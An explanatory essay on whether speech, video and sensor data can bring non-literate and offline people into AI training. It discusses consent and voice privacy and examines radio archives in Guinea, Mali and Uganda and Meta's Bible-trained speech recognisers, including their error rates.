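# Whether speech, video and sensor data will represent non-literate and offline populations

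## The people, the question and how recordings become training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in large collections of text, much of it from the web. People who write little or do not use the internet add almost nothing to those collections. A model may still learn a good deal about them, but secondhand, from what officials, missionaries, aid agencies and anthropologists have written. Developers now also train models on recorded speech, video and sensor readings, all of which can include people who write nothing. Such recordings might represent non-literate and offline people more directly in AI systems, but they might also become another way for other people to describe them.

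### Two populations that partly overlap

In the newest count of people offline, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of humanity, use the internet and 2 billion do not. In low-income countries 32 per cent of people are online, against 93 per cent in high-income ones. The share is 63 per cent in rural areas against 82 per cent in towns and cities, and 74 per cent among women against 79 per cent among men. Lack of signal explains little of this, because about 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Even if everyone beyond that reach is offline, roughly seven in eight offline people live where a phone could connect. Cost is a more likely obstacle. In the least developed countries the median mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average national income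 per head, three times the usual affordability target. In low-income countries only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

Literacy statistics come from UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, and measure only basic reading and writing. They count people aged 15 or over as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short simple statement about everyday life (ESCWA, *Adult literacy rate*). By that standard, 88 per cent of adults were literate in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). *60 years on, global literacy reaches 88%* (Banerjee, 2026) reports from UNESCO's figures that at least 739 million adults were not literate, almost two-thirds of them women. Central and Southern Asia has 347 million of them and sub-Saharan Africa 225 million. The number in sub-Saharan Africa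 has grown from 196 million since 2015, even though the literacy rate rose, because the population grew faster.

These numbers are imprecise. Survey interviewers typically ask people whether they and their relatives can read, without testing anyone, and the United Nations' *Target 4.6 replacement proposal from Singapore metadata* notes that the question varies by country. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) cautions that the measure cannot show whether a person can fill out a job application or follow health instructions. An unknown number of people therefore count as literate but understand little of what they read.

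The offline population is nearly three times the size of the non-literate one. Even if every non-literate adult were offline, well over a billion other people would be offline too. They would be small children and adults who can read but lack the money, skill or wish to go online. Someone who cannot read may also own a smartphone, send voice messages and watch videos.

Language also keeps out some people who can read and have an internet connection. *Let's Talk, Not Type* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026) describes the case of Guaraní, an official language of Paraguay. At home, 30 per cent of people there mostly speak Guaraní and another 38.7 per cent mix it with Spanish. Between 2017 and 2024, internet use among people aged ten and over rose from 61.1 to 81.6 per cent. But Guaraní remains scarce online because schools, offices and software use Spanish, and bilingual people switch to Spanish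 whenever they have to read or type.

The hardest case is a person to whom all these conditions apply, such as a millet farmer in western Niger who speaks Zarma, cannot read and has no phone of her own, though her nephew has one.

### What writing is supposed to change

How much a text-trained model misses about her depends partly on whether people who rely on speech organise knowledge differently from people who write. *Orality and Literacy* (1982), by the American Jesuit and literary scholar Walter Ong, makes the best-known case that they do. Ong argued that in a culture without writing, knowledge survives only if people keep repeating it, so they put it into forms that are easy to remember, such as proverbs, rhythm, stock phrases and stories about striking characters. In his account, oral speech joins statements with "and" where a writer would subordinate one to another, repeats itself,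 and stays close to practical life. He thought lists, definitions and abstract categories came with writing. He relied on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria showed non-literate peasants a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which did not belong. Many would not exclude the log, reasoning that tools are useless without something to work on.

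Ruth Finnegan, an anthropologist who had done fieldwork among the Limba of Sierra Leone, thought this divide far too sharp. In *Oral Poetry* (1977) and *Literacy and Orality* (1988) she collected cases that do not fit it. Somali poets might work on a poem at length before anyone heard it, and reciters then passed it on nearly word for word, as Ong's readers would expect of a written text. The Limba she knew reflected on their own language and their neighbours' without the help of writing. In many of the places she discussed, speech and writing had also mixed for centuries.

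Luria's evidence also had a flaw: his literate subjects had been to some kind of school, so nobody could tell whether literacy or schooling had changed them. The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to study the two separately among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, dating from the early nineteenth century, which people learn from friends or relatives and use for letters and accounts. Some Vai learn Arabic through the Qur'an, and some learn English at school. In the 1970s Scribner and Cole gave all these groups, and their non-literate neighbours, tests of sorting, memory and logic. *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that learning the Vai script alone did not cause a general shift towards abstract thinking. Schooling did make a difference, chiefly to how well people explained their answers. The script improved particular skills that its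 users practised, such as giving clear instructions for a board game to someone who had never seen it.

The Vai results count heavily against the idea of a separate "oral mind". They are consistent with a more modest claim, that communities which rely on speech keep much of their knowledge in stories, sayings and demonstrations, spread across many people's memories. Adorno and colleagues take a version of this claim from work by Sherwani and others (2009) on interface design. If this claim holds, the system answering the farmer's call doesn't need a special kind of intelligence, but what she knows is expressed in kinds of talk that written collections contain very little of.

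### The argument for speech, and the doubt

Piskala (2026), in *The text-centric bias in foundation models must be revisited*, attributes the dominance of text to a feedback loop. Interfaces shape what people express. People learn to type keywords into a search box, for example, whereas a microphone lets them ask a whole question. What they express becomes training data for the next models, which then shape what people expect of an interface. If a microphone replaces the keyboard, the loop starts to favour speech. People already speak about three times as fast as they type on a phone (roughly 153 words a minute against 52), and Piskala regards the remaining obstacle as mostly habit.

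The argument is stronger for the farmer than for the office worker, because the farmer has no typing habit to break. Piskala (2026) adds in *Beyond Text*, the slides for the same paper, that the people whom speech recognition serves worst are often those who rely on speech most. Training could also start before the farmer begins talking to machines. Tembine, Bamia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* that predominantly oral languages look poor in data only because researchers count text. They write that many of these languages have rich sound archives and that newer methods can learn from raw audio without transcripts. Together, these claims imply that people left out of the written web could be represented in AI systems through their own words, first from old recordings and later from daily use.

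The reasoning here is stronger than the evidence. Piskala's figures on voice habits come from an informal online poll of 200 people, which he warns leans towards the tech-literate. The loop also begins with an interface, so a person who never uses one adds no data. The existing speech he wants models to learn from consists of podcasts, meetings, lectures and voice messages, few of which include the farmer. Poor recognition can also reverse the loop, because people give up or change language, as Guaraní speakers do, and even less of their own language is recorded. As for the archives, "many" covers thousands of languages at once, so anyone who wants to train on them has to find out how many hours exist for each language and who holds the recordings.

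A more basic problem is that a recording captures only part of an exchange. When an older woman advises the farmer at the edge of a field, she may crumble the soil as she talks, and a neighbour may contradict her. Audio records the words but not the soil, and even video, which shows her hand, leaves out what everyone present already knew. The presence of a visitor with a microphone also changes how people talk. Speech read from a script, speech that answers a prompt (elicited speech) and speech that would have happened without the recorder (naturally occurring speech) can differ so much that a model trained on one performs poorly on another.

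Recordings also depend on whom collectors choose to record. CLEAR Global's *Why the data behind voice technology matters*, by the head of a non-profit that builds language data, describes existing voice collections as narrow and dominated by young men and urban accents. Rural women, who may use different words and accents, are left out. This is one organisation's experience, and it has an interest in funding for better data, but the bias it describes is what one would expect when collectors work where travel is cheap and recruit through phones.

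### Users and sources

Suppose that the nephew's phone gains an assistant that handles Zarma. The farmer tells it that the first rain came but none has fallen for ten days, and asks whether she should sow again or wait. The system recognises every word she says. It then tells her to measure soil moisture, buy certified short-season seed and apply fertiliser. This advice comes from manuals that agronomists wrote abroad for farms with machinery and credit.

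She is now represented as a user, because the system understands her speech and can serve her. The women she works with might have reasoned from which of her fields holds water, who still has seed to lend, and what happened the year everybody sowed again too soon. A system that had learned from such reasoning what the group knows, how it argues and what it values would represent the group as sources. The manual's advice may well bring the better harvest, but a system that has not learned the neighbours' reasoning cannot weigh it against the manual.

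Either kind of representation can exist without the other. A company could train a model on recordings of village elders and sell it only in English. The reverse, a system that serves people in their own language but contains none of their knowledge, is more common. Adorno and colleagues, for example, propose six cooperating software agents that handle a whole conversation in Guaraní. When a user says "Che ahenduse purahei" (I want to listen to music), one agent turns the sentence into a command to play music. If she then says "Nda che gustái" (I don't like it), another identifies "it" as the current song and skips it. They want Guaraní speakers to collect and check the training speech, including the everyday mixture with Spanish called Jopará. They would judge the result by whether people complete tasks, recover from misunderstandings, get replies at a natural pace and trust that their recordings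 stay under their control. Such a system would serve Guaraní speakers much better, but it could pass all these tests without containing any of their knowledge.

### From sound wave to model

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Speech systems commonly keep 16,000 measurements per second, so a ten-second question from the farmer becomes a row of 160,000 numbers, called the waveform. Software then cuts long recordings into clips, estimates which language is spoken and drops what appears to be silence or noise. Errors begin at this stage, for example with Guaraní words that contain a brief catch in the throat, the *puso*. Adorno and colleagues point out that this pause does not mean the speaker has finished, but a system that uses silence to detect the end of speech may cut her off.

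Next, a neural network called an encoder turns the waveform into a much shorter series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that each summarise the sound around one instant. Encoders typically produce fifty vectors a second, so the ten-second question becomes 500 vectors. Developers can train an encoder by self-supervised pre-training, in which they hide stretches of a recording and have the network predict what was there. This requires many hours of audio but no transcripts. Systems differ in what they do with the vectors next.

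One branch leads to a transcript. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) picks the most probable letters or words, a text model reads them and writes an answer, and a third program speaks it aloud. Piskala notes that tone, emphasis, hesitation and emotion all disappear at the transcript. For an unwritten language the chain breaks altogether, as Tembine and colleagues stress, since recognition and translation both need a written form. The usual measure of quality is the word error rate:

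word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Word error rate gives every word equal weight. If a system drops "not" from a ten-word sentence, its error rate is only 10 per cent, even though the omission reverses the meaning.

The other branch turns the vectors into sound units. Software sorts them into a few hundred or a few thousand clusters and replaces each vector with its cluster's number, so the question becomes a string such as 41, 41, 212, 7. A speech language model learns to predict the next number in such strings, as a text model predicts the next word. Researchers call the model textless if it uses no text at all. This route needs no spelling and can keep more of the rhythm and melody of speech, although clusters that mainly capture consonants and vowels blur those too. It also takes more computation because the strings are long.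 Piskala gives a rate of 50 to 75 units a second. By his figure for speaking speed, a second of talk holds about two and a half words, or three to four of the word fragments that text models process. The audio string is therefore some fifteen to twenty times longer than the text, although Piskala says its rate approaches the density of text.

How much a model can learn from speech alone is a separate problem, and the developers of most current systems avoid it. According to Piskala's slides, they start with a model already trained on text and attach audio to it. The farmer's sound units therefore go into a model that learned about farming from writing.

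Software samples still frames from a video, often one or two a second, cuts each frame into small squares and turns each square into a vector. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 16 by 16 gives 196 vectors. The developers then train the model to predict hidden squares or later frames, or to match a clip to a caption. Captions reintroduce text, which a stranger or another model may have written. Either could easily caption footage of the farmer closing a seed hole with her heel as "woman walking in field". Sensor data, such as phone logs or satellite measurements, reach a model as tables and grids of numbers, and somebody else has to explain what the numbers represent.

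### Consent from people who do not read

Informed consent requires that a person learns what will happen to her data, understands it and agrees freely. Consent is usually recorded on a signed form, which is no use to someone who cannot read it. Research ethics rules have long allowed alternatives. International guidelines for clinical trials call for an impartial witness to the whole consent discussion when a participant cannot read. United States rules let a review board waive signatures for low-risk studies in communities where people do not normally sign forms, if the researchers document consent in some other way. In the field, someone can explain the project in the participant's language, ask her to say in her own words what she is agreeing to, and record her spoken yes.

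The difficult part is explaining what she is agreeing to. She knows what it means to speak on the radio, but nothing in the life of someone who has never used the internet resembles "training a model", and the collectors may not know who will use the recording in five years. If she changes her mind, an archive can delete the file, but that does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Her consent also does not cover the child talking in the background, and some knowledge belongs to a community, which may claim collective control over it.

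Taking the farmer's name off the file does not make her anonymous, because her voice can still identify her. Each voice has its own resonances, set by the size and shape of the throat and mouth, as well as its own accent and rhythm. For speaker recognition, developers train an encoder to produce similar vectors for clips of the same person. The software reports a match if the angle between two clips' vectors is small enough. Noise or a bad phone line makes this less reliable, but anyone who has another clip of the farmer can try it, and in a small language community her neighbours will recognise her without software. For this reason, CLEAR Global asks for particular care over consent in conflict zones. Keeping only a transcript would remove her voice, but it would also lose everything else in the recording, including her accent and rhythm.

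### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to projects as different as a radio archive in Guinea and phone records in Togo.

1. Whom did the collectors record? They may have reached the farmer or only her nephew in the city, and she may have been reading, answering a prompt or simply talking.
2. What survives processing? Her question may reach the model as spelled words, as sound units or as a few frames with a stranger's caption, or a filter may have thrown it out.
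3. What does the model learn from it? It may learn to recognise Zarma, which serves her as a user, or it may also learn how she and her neighbours decide when to sow.
4. Who consented, and who keeps control? Somebody agreed to the recording, perhaps the farmer, perhaps a broadcaster, an employer or a phone company, and somebody decides today who may copy it, sell it or delete it.

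## Radio archives in Guinea and Uganda

Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues (2025), who built a speech collection from Malian broadcasts, write in *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* that radio and television are the only large, readily available source of natural speech for many African languages. Stations have already recorded this speech for their own purposes, so researchers don't have to go from village to village recording it themselves. Researchers in Guinea and Mali trained speech software on broadcasts, and a United Nations team in Uganda searched them to learn what people were saying.

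### A contact book in Maninka, Pular and Susu

In *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) set out to build an assistant that would let people save phone contacts by speaking Maninka, Pular or Susu. About 10 million people speak these languages, mostly in countries where the majority of adults cannot read, and no speech recogniser existed for any of them. *Why AI Needs to Be Able to Understand All the World's Languages*, in Scientific American, describes how two of the Guinea researchers asked Aissatou, a new friend from a village, to save their numbers in her phone. She answered in Susu that she could not, because she had not gone to school.

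The team put together two collections. For the first, six Guinean stations donated archives of news and other shows in more than ten languages. The researchers cut 17,091 random half-minute clips from them, 142 hours in all. They tried to leave out files that were mostly music, but the collection still contains some music, as well as phone calls, noise and clips with several speakers. For the second, 33 men and 16 women were recorded speaking short prompted phrases, 105 in all. These were 25 common first names and, in French and each of the three local languages, 20 other phrases: a wake word, seven commands such as "add a person", the ten digits, "mom" and "dad". The second collection has 10,083 clips, but three devices recorded at once in most sessions, so people spoke far fewer phrases.

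The radio clips had no transcripts, so the team used them for self-supervised pre-training. Their encoder, wav2vec, is a Facebook design that learns to distinguish the sound that comes next from random decoys. They compared their radio-trained version with Facebook's own, trained on English audiobooks, and with plain spectrograms (charts of how much energy the sound has at each pitch), which involve no pre-training. For each of the three, a small second network learned to identify the phrase or the language.

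| Input to the second network | Right phrase, out of 105 | Right language, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| Encoder trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks | 88.8% | 65.2% |
| Encoder trained on 142 hours of Guinean radio | 88.0% | 79.1% |

The radio encoder almost matched the English one at recognising phrases, although it was trained on about a seventh as much audio, and much noisier audio. Its small deficit came from French and the first names; in the three local languages, the two encoders were within about a percentage point of each other. The radio encoder was clearly better at telling the languages apart, though that test used only 84 clips. These results show that noisy radio is usable, but they are weaker evidence that local radio is necessary, because English audiobooks did just as well on the task the assistant needed. Meta has since used pre-training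 on a much larger scale to build a recogniser for 1,600 languages.

The assistant could add, find, change, delete or call a contact, but it could not take a message or answer a question, and it recognised only 25 names. Doumbouya and colleagues judged it ready for use, but they report no trial with people like Aissatou. The phone number in their example has nine digits. If the software got each digit right 88 per cent of the time, independently, it would get the whole number right only about one time in three. The researchers expect better accuracy in practice, because the assistant has to choose among only a few phrases in one language at any moment. But even at 98 per cent per digit, about one number in six would be wrong. The researchers left uses in farming, small loans and education for future work.

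The archive contributed less than its 142 hours might suggest. The team found that the stretches of sound that most influenced the language decision lasted 40 to 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a single speech sound or syllable. The encoder had learned how Guinean languages sound, but nothing in the tests suggests it had learned anything about what people were discussing on air. This is what the previous section called representation as users.

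### Whole sentences in Bambara

Diarra and colleagues at the RobotsMali lab in Bamako gathered about 300 hours of Bambara recordings from four Malian broadcasters. In December 2025 they published 161 hours as a collection called Kunkado. A program transcribed the whole collection, and seven annotators corrected the transcripts for 39 hours of it. The correction took roughly 1,260 hours, or 32 hours of work for each hour of audio. The team kept the slang, French and background noise that collectors often tell speakers to avoid.

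Training on 33 of the corrected hours lowered the word error rate of their best model on radio speech from 44.5 to 37.1 per cent, so it still gets more than a third of the words wrong. This result is not directly comparable with the 88 per cent accuracy from Guinea. The 2021 Guinean system only had to pick one of 105 known phrases, which is enough for people to operate a small menu by voice. The Malian Kunkado model has the harder and more useful job of writing down whatever people say.

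The annotators had marked laughter, crying, prayers and switches into French in the transcripts. Models trained on transcripts with these marks and inconsistent number formats rarely got below a 70 per cent error rate. The team therefore made the numbers uniform and removed the language-switch marks, the punctuation and some of the sound labels, but kept the French words.

Human judges rated a model fine-tuned on Kunkado above one trained on 98 additional hours of cleaner speech, even though the Kunkado model had the higher word error rate on the same clips (39.4 against 36.1 per cent). It handled names, hesitations, French and background noise better. The test used only 45 clips lasting three minutes in total, a third of them from Kunkado itself, and the higher-rated model scored only 59.5 points out of 135. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between models for everyday speech on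 word error rate alone.

### Searching the airwaves in Uganda

UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-analysis initiative, wanted to know what worried rural Ugandans, few of whom used social media. In the 2014 census, 55 per cent of households named radio as their main source of information and 7 per cent named the internet. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda*, estimate that the country's 216 stations broadcast 7.5 million words a day, which on their assumptions is about 970 hours of talk. Correcting transcripts of one day's talk at the Malian pace would take about 31,000 hours.

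Global Pulse's Kampala lab worked with Stellenbosch University in South Africa and Makerere University in Kampala to build a tool that finds the few passages of radio worth a person's time. Small computers with antennas in Kampala and Gulu picked up the broadcasts, and speech recognisers turned them into text in Luganda, Acholi and Ugandan English. The team had only about ten hours of transcribed speech per language to train the recognisers. The Luganda and Acholi hours came entirely from phone-in shows, according to *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (2019), so the training data included callers' voices. The recognisers also needed written text to learn which words tend to follow which. For Acholi, the main text available was a translation of the Bible, a Stellenbosch researcher says in WEAA's *Turn On, Tune In, Transcribe*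 (2016). The first version got two words in ten right. The 2017 version got about five in ten right in Luganda and six in ten in Acholi, and callers were harder to recognise than newsreaders.

Half the words are enough to guess the topic, because people discussing a topic usually use several related words. The analysts wrote three lists of words and phrases for each topic. For health, the software flagged a passage if it found a word from the first list, such as *omusawo* (doctor) or *eddagala* (medicine). Words on the second list, such as *obulamu* (health or life), counted as extra evidence. The software rejected any passage containing a phrase from the third list, such as *okulya obulamu*, which literally means "eating life" but is used to mean enjoying oneself. People then listened to the flagged clips, discarded the false matches, translated the rest literally into English and noted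 the type of speaker.

Most of the work was in that last step. The analysts had checked 80,166 matches by the time of the report, and about 96 per cent were irrelevant. Almost a quarter were advertisements. They fully transcribed, translated and categorised 873 passages, and the pilot studies are based on these. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis mention "a relatively small team of analysts" but don't give its size. The engineers later tried to do without transcripts. For one Luganda version, described in *Feature exploration for almost zero-resource ASR-free keyword spotting* (2018), they trained the keyword spotter on recordings of just 18 isolated words. That makes it quicker to add a language, but it also makes the choice of words matter more. The humanitarian agency chose the keywords, so the system could easily miss a worry that nobody in the agency's office had thought of.

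There were five pilots, with mixed results:

- On refugees from South Sudan, talk in mid-2016 was largely welcoming, with concerns about farmland and firewood. Rumours of cholera in the settlements were on air two days before the government announced an outbreak. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis do not say whether anyone acted on them.
- On small disasters, northern stations carried detailed reports, including one of about 400 elephants eating the millet and sorghum in two sub-counties. Stations in the central region had less to offer.
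- On health services, people complained that government doctors took medicines to their own private clinics.
- On malaria, the search found almost nothing. Luganda has no specific word for the disease, only *omusujja*, fever.
- On a Save the Children campaign, the software caught 23 of 34 broadcasts of a song.

The Guinean encoder never learned the kind of local knowledge contained in the reports of elephants and medicine thefts. In Uganda, the software learned only to find such reports, and human listeners and translators passed them on to officials.

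The UN kept using the tool after the pilots, including to track COVID-19 rumours for the health ministry. According to UN Global Pulse's *Radio mining helps Uganda fight COVID misinformation*, precise measures of its impact are not available, and partners preferred written reports to the online dashboards. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, calls the project short-lived but a valuable proof of concept. Makerere researchers continued the approach. In *Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions*, Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues searched six stations for talk about Ebola in late 2022 and found that people were hesitant about the vaccines because they believed nobody had tested them where the virus came from. Their speech recogniser still had a word error rate of 47 per cent on Luganda radio.

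### Who speaks and who listens

*The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus* (Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues, 2022) has the best count of men's and women's voices on air. Five people listened to 82.7 hours of Luganda radio and noted whether they heard men or women. Men spoke alone in 67.8 hours, women alone in 7.5, and both in 7.4. A recogniser trained on this material would therefore get about nine hours of men alone for every hour of women alone. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis also found that men joined talk shows much more often than women, and that middle-aged and elderly men seemed to join more than the young. Some shows don't call listeners back, so callers pay for the call, which can keep out the poorest. None of these studies recorded whether the speakers could read.

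The audience is much broader. BBC Media Action's *Uganda Media Landscape report* (2019) describes radio as the most regular source of news in Uganda. It also cites a 2017/18 survey in which only 7.1 per cent of rural respondents and 9.5 per cent of women had used the internet in the past year. Many offline people therefore listen to programmes they never speak on. The farmer in Niger could follow a phone-in on a neighbour's radio but would have to borrow her nephew's phone to take part.

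Recruiting volunteers online can correct a gender imbalance, but it excludes people who are offline or cannot read. Mukiibi and colleagues also used Luganda recordings from Common Voice, a website where volunteers read sentences aloud. Women gave 39 per cent of these recordings and men 34 per cent, with the rest anonymous. People in their fifties gave only 3 per cent.

### What a caller agreed to

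People who call a radio phone-in agree to be heard by whoever is tuned in that day, but not to a search of every station for people who mention HIV or to software learning from their voices. Until recently, they were also partly protected because nobody could listen to 216 stations at once. Lindsey Kukunda, a Ugandan journalist quoted by WEAA, worried that a caller might change their mind while the recording remained, and that people in a country as small as Uganda would recognize the voice. The risks can be political. One passage in the health pilot described a doctor refusing to treat a patient who had "voted badly", and the UN's partners on other pilots included the Office of the Prime Minister.

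The reply is that broadcasts are public and many callers want officials to hear them. Phone-ins also carry local events that are "not formally recorded anywhere else", according to UN Global Pulse's *Using machine learning to analyse radio content in Uganda*. On this view, if aid agencies may not listen, they will plan for rural people without hearing from them. This slightly overstates the case, because Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis mention two projects, Africa's Voices and TracFM, that put questions to radio audiences and collect the answers by text message, so respondents know that someone is asking. But having to write a text message excludes many of the people at issue here.

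The reply is convincing for the UN's use because the lab published trends without identifying speakers, restricted access to the recordings and discarded irrelevant ones after each pilot. It is less convincing for open speech collections. In Guinea and Mali the stations gave permission, and the researchers put the recordings online for anyone to download, search or train on. The Makerere team trained on 120.7 transcribed hours and published the 20 that a station had cleared. A station can license its recordings, but it cannot consent for a caller who never imagined this use, and none of these teams describes asking callers. Even where researchers recruited speakers directly, the record is inconsistent. Doumbouya and colleagues state that all their participants were adults but give the speakers' ages as 5 to 76.

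For future programmes, a presenter could tell callers before they go on air that others may record and reuse what they say. A broadcaster can also keep control of the recordings, as one has done with Māori radio recordings. Neither step helps with callers already in the archives, who may be identified only by a first name and a village, or only by their voice.

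## Meta's speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Christian organisations have recorded the New Testament in more than a thousand languages. In 2023 Meta used those recordings to build a speech recogniser for 1,107 languages. Its successor, Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before.

### New Testament readings as training data

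Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* how they built the 2023 system, Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS). They took recordings and the matching text from Faith Comes By Hearing, an American Christian ministry, and from two Bible websites. Software aligned each chapter's audio with its text and cut it into verses of about 12 seconds. For each language, the team then trained a trial recogniser on half the verses, used it to transcribe the other half, and discarded verses whose transcripts differed too much from the printed text. This left 44,700 hours, or about 40 hours per language. They had another 7,700 hours of audio without text, in 3,809 languages, which they could still use to help train software that identifies which language someone is speaking.

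Faith Comes By Hearing produces audio Bibles so that people, including those who cannot read, can hear scripture in their own language. The recordings contain a translated book and none of these listeners' own speech. According to *MaSS* (2019), an earlier collection from the same source, the versions use between one and 25 speakers, all of them native. Some versions are acted and some have background music, depending on what the community wants. In Meta's collection, nearly every recording has a single speaker, usually a man. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection for training synthetic voices, lists the material's advantages for engineers: long stretches of continuous reading, carefully edited text and nearly the same content in every language.

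Pratap and colleagues tested whether these male readers had made the recogniser worse for women. They compared its errors on men and women reading Wikipedia sentences aloud in 27 languages. The average error rates were very similar, and the recogniser did worse on men in 14 languages and on women in 13. It showed large differences between men and women in some languages, but so did a comparison model trained on Wikipedia sentences.

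Meta also tested MMS for religious bias in 51 languages. Its researchers listed words at least twice as common in the Bible text as on the web, then counted how often MMS wrote them when transcribing Wikipedia sentences. MMS's rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than the comparison model's. In Persian, MMS wrote the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" four times, while the comparison model never did. The list was crude, since the English version included "you" and "that".

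Both results are reassuring but limited. The speakers were reading aloud, and the tests could include only languages that already had other recordings, so they cover few of the small languages that MMS added.

Pratap and colleagues also consulted Christian ethicists, who thought most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred to use in machine learning. The researchers do not discuss what the readers, who had made the recordings for a religious project, might think of this use.

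### From scripture to ordinary talk

A speech recogniser trained on Bible readings can do much worse on other kinds of speech. In Ghana, Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) tested seven recognisers for Akan, which has about 10 million speakers, in *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets*. One was OpenAI's Whisper, further trained on one man's Bible readings. It got about 37 per cent of words wrong on Bible passages it had not heard before, and about 80 per cent wrong when people described pictures in their own words. A model trained on picture descriptions got about 30 per cent of words wrong on descriptions and 78 per cent wrong on scripture. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on one kind of speech, not from using Bible readings in particular.

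Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*. They compared Bible readings with recordings about teenage health, using only 50 clips for each test. The word error rate rose from 54 to 62 per cent in Twi, a form of Akan, and from 61 to 64 per cent in Ewe, but fell from 75 to 56 per cent in Dagbani. They then trained a different, compact model on about 90,000 Bible clips and tested it on health recordings. The training lowered the model's error rate in all three languages, but the rates were still 95 per cent in Twi, 88 per cent in Dagbani and 65 per cent in Ewe, which is too high for a conversation about contraception.

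Neither team tested Meta's systems, and *WaxalNet* (2026) notes that few of the large multilingual recognisers have been tested on spontaneous African speech. The most direct evidence comes from *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), by Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues at Meta. They trained one model on the Bible readings alone and others on a wider mixture that included those readings. They then tested all the models on three other collections, which are mostly recordings of people reading aloud. The table gives character error rates, which work like word error rates but count letters.

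| Test recordings | Trained on Bible readings only | Trained on the mixture, minus the tested collection | Trained on the whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 35.7% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Common Voice | 43.4% | 33.5% | 19.6% |

On Wikipedia sentences, the model trained only on the Bible readings got three times as many letters wrong as the model trained on all the data. The Bible readings covered every language in these tests, so missing languages cannot explain the difference. Training on more varied data helped even when that data did not include the collection being tested.

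### How Omnilingual ASR works

The encoder, which turns sound into vectors, belongs to the same wav2vec family as the one trained on Guinean radio, but it is vastly larger. It learned from 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts: 3.84 million hours in 1,239 identified languages, and 460,000 hours whose language nobody had identified. For each instant that the software hides during training, the encoder has to pick the true sound from a line-up that also contains 100 decoys from elsewhere in the same recording. Training reduces this quantity:

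loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)) ÷ sum of exp(sim(c, q′)) over all 101 candidates q′ ]

Here c is the vector that the encoder computes for the hidden instant from the sound around it, q is the code for the true sound, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If c is equally similar to all 101 candidates, the loss is log 101, or about 4.6. The loss falls as c becomes more similar to q and less similar to the decoys.

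If the software drew recordings at random, most would come from the languages with the most audio. Within each source, the team therefore drew each language in proportion to the square root of its share of the audio. A language with 10,000 times less audio than another came up only 100 times less often.

Meta released two kinds of decoder, the part that turns vectors into letters. The simpler kind, called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), assigns a letter or a blank to each vector, then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so that "ss-u-s-uu" becomes "susu". The other kind works like the language model behind a chatbot, producing one letter at a time based on the audio and the letters so far. A user can also specify the language and script. This kind makes fewer errors and produced Meta's best results.

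A decoder trained to produce plausible text can also make plausible mistakes. Mensah and colleagues found this in Whisper, which has the same general type of decoder. Whisper transcribed the biblical name "Nebukadnezar" as the plausible but meaningless "Neburankan", while a CTC model produced the visibly broken "NebukaX". A clerk might notice "NebukaX" but miss "Neburankan", and the millet farmer in Niger could not check either one.

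This difference also matters for religious bias. Meta attributed the low bias of MMS to CTC, which it considered far more constrained than decoders resembling language models. The best versions of Omnilingual ASR use the less constrained type of decoder, so the MMS test does not establish whether their bias is also low.

The most novel feature lets people add a language without retraining the model. The team trained a special version of the model to transcribe a recording when given several other recordings in the same language with their transcripts. Because this training covered many languages, the model can do the same in a new one if a speaker supplies a handful of transcribed recordings. To test this, Keren and colleagues kept 32 languages out of training. In those languages, a CTC model given no examples got 26.3 per cent of letters wrong, and the special version given ten examples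 got 14.4 per cent wrong.

German was one of the withheld languages. For "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next), a model without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes", which records the sounds fairly well. With examples, the model used German spellings such as "was" and "nächstes", so much of what the examples provide may be spelling conventions. The conditions were also favourable, since the examples came from the same collection as the test recordings and half of the 32 languages had plenty of data.

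People who have more transcribed speech can get more accurate results by further training one of the small released models. Training on 6.5 hours of Nigerian Fulfulde lowered the character error rate to 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for Meta's largest general model. The training takes about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a university can arrange more easily than a village association can.

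### What the error rates mean

Keren and colleagues count a language as reasonably served if Meta's system gets no more than 10 per cent of characters wrong. The system meets that standard for 78 per cent of the 1,570 languages in their main comparison. It does so for about 95 per cent of languages with more than ten hours of transcribed speech, but for only 195 of the 546 with less (36 per cent). The average character error rate for those 546 languages is 18 per cent.

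A system that gets 10 per cent of letters wrong can get far more words wrong, because one wrong letter can spoil a word. The Bible-trained Akan model got 11 per cent of letters and 37 per cent of words wrong on scripture. A language could therefore just pass Meta's test while the system gets about a third of its words wrong. That may be good enough for finding a story in an archive, as the Ugandan radio searches showed, but it is risky for a message about medicine.

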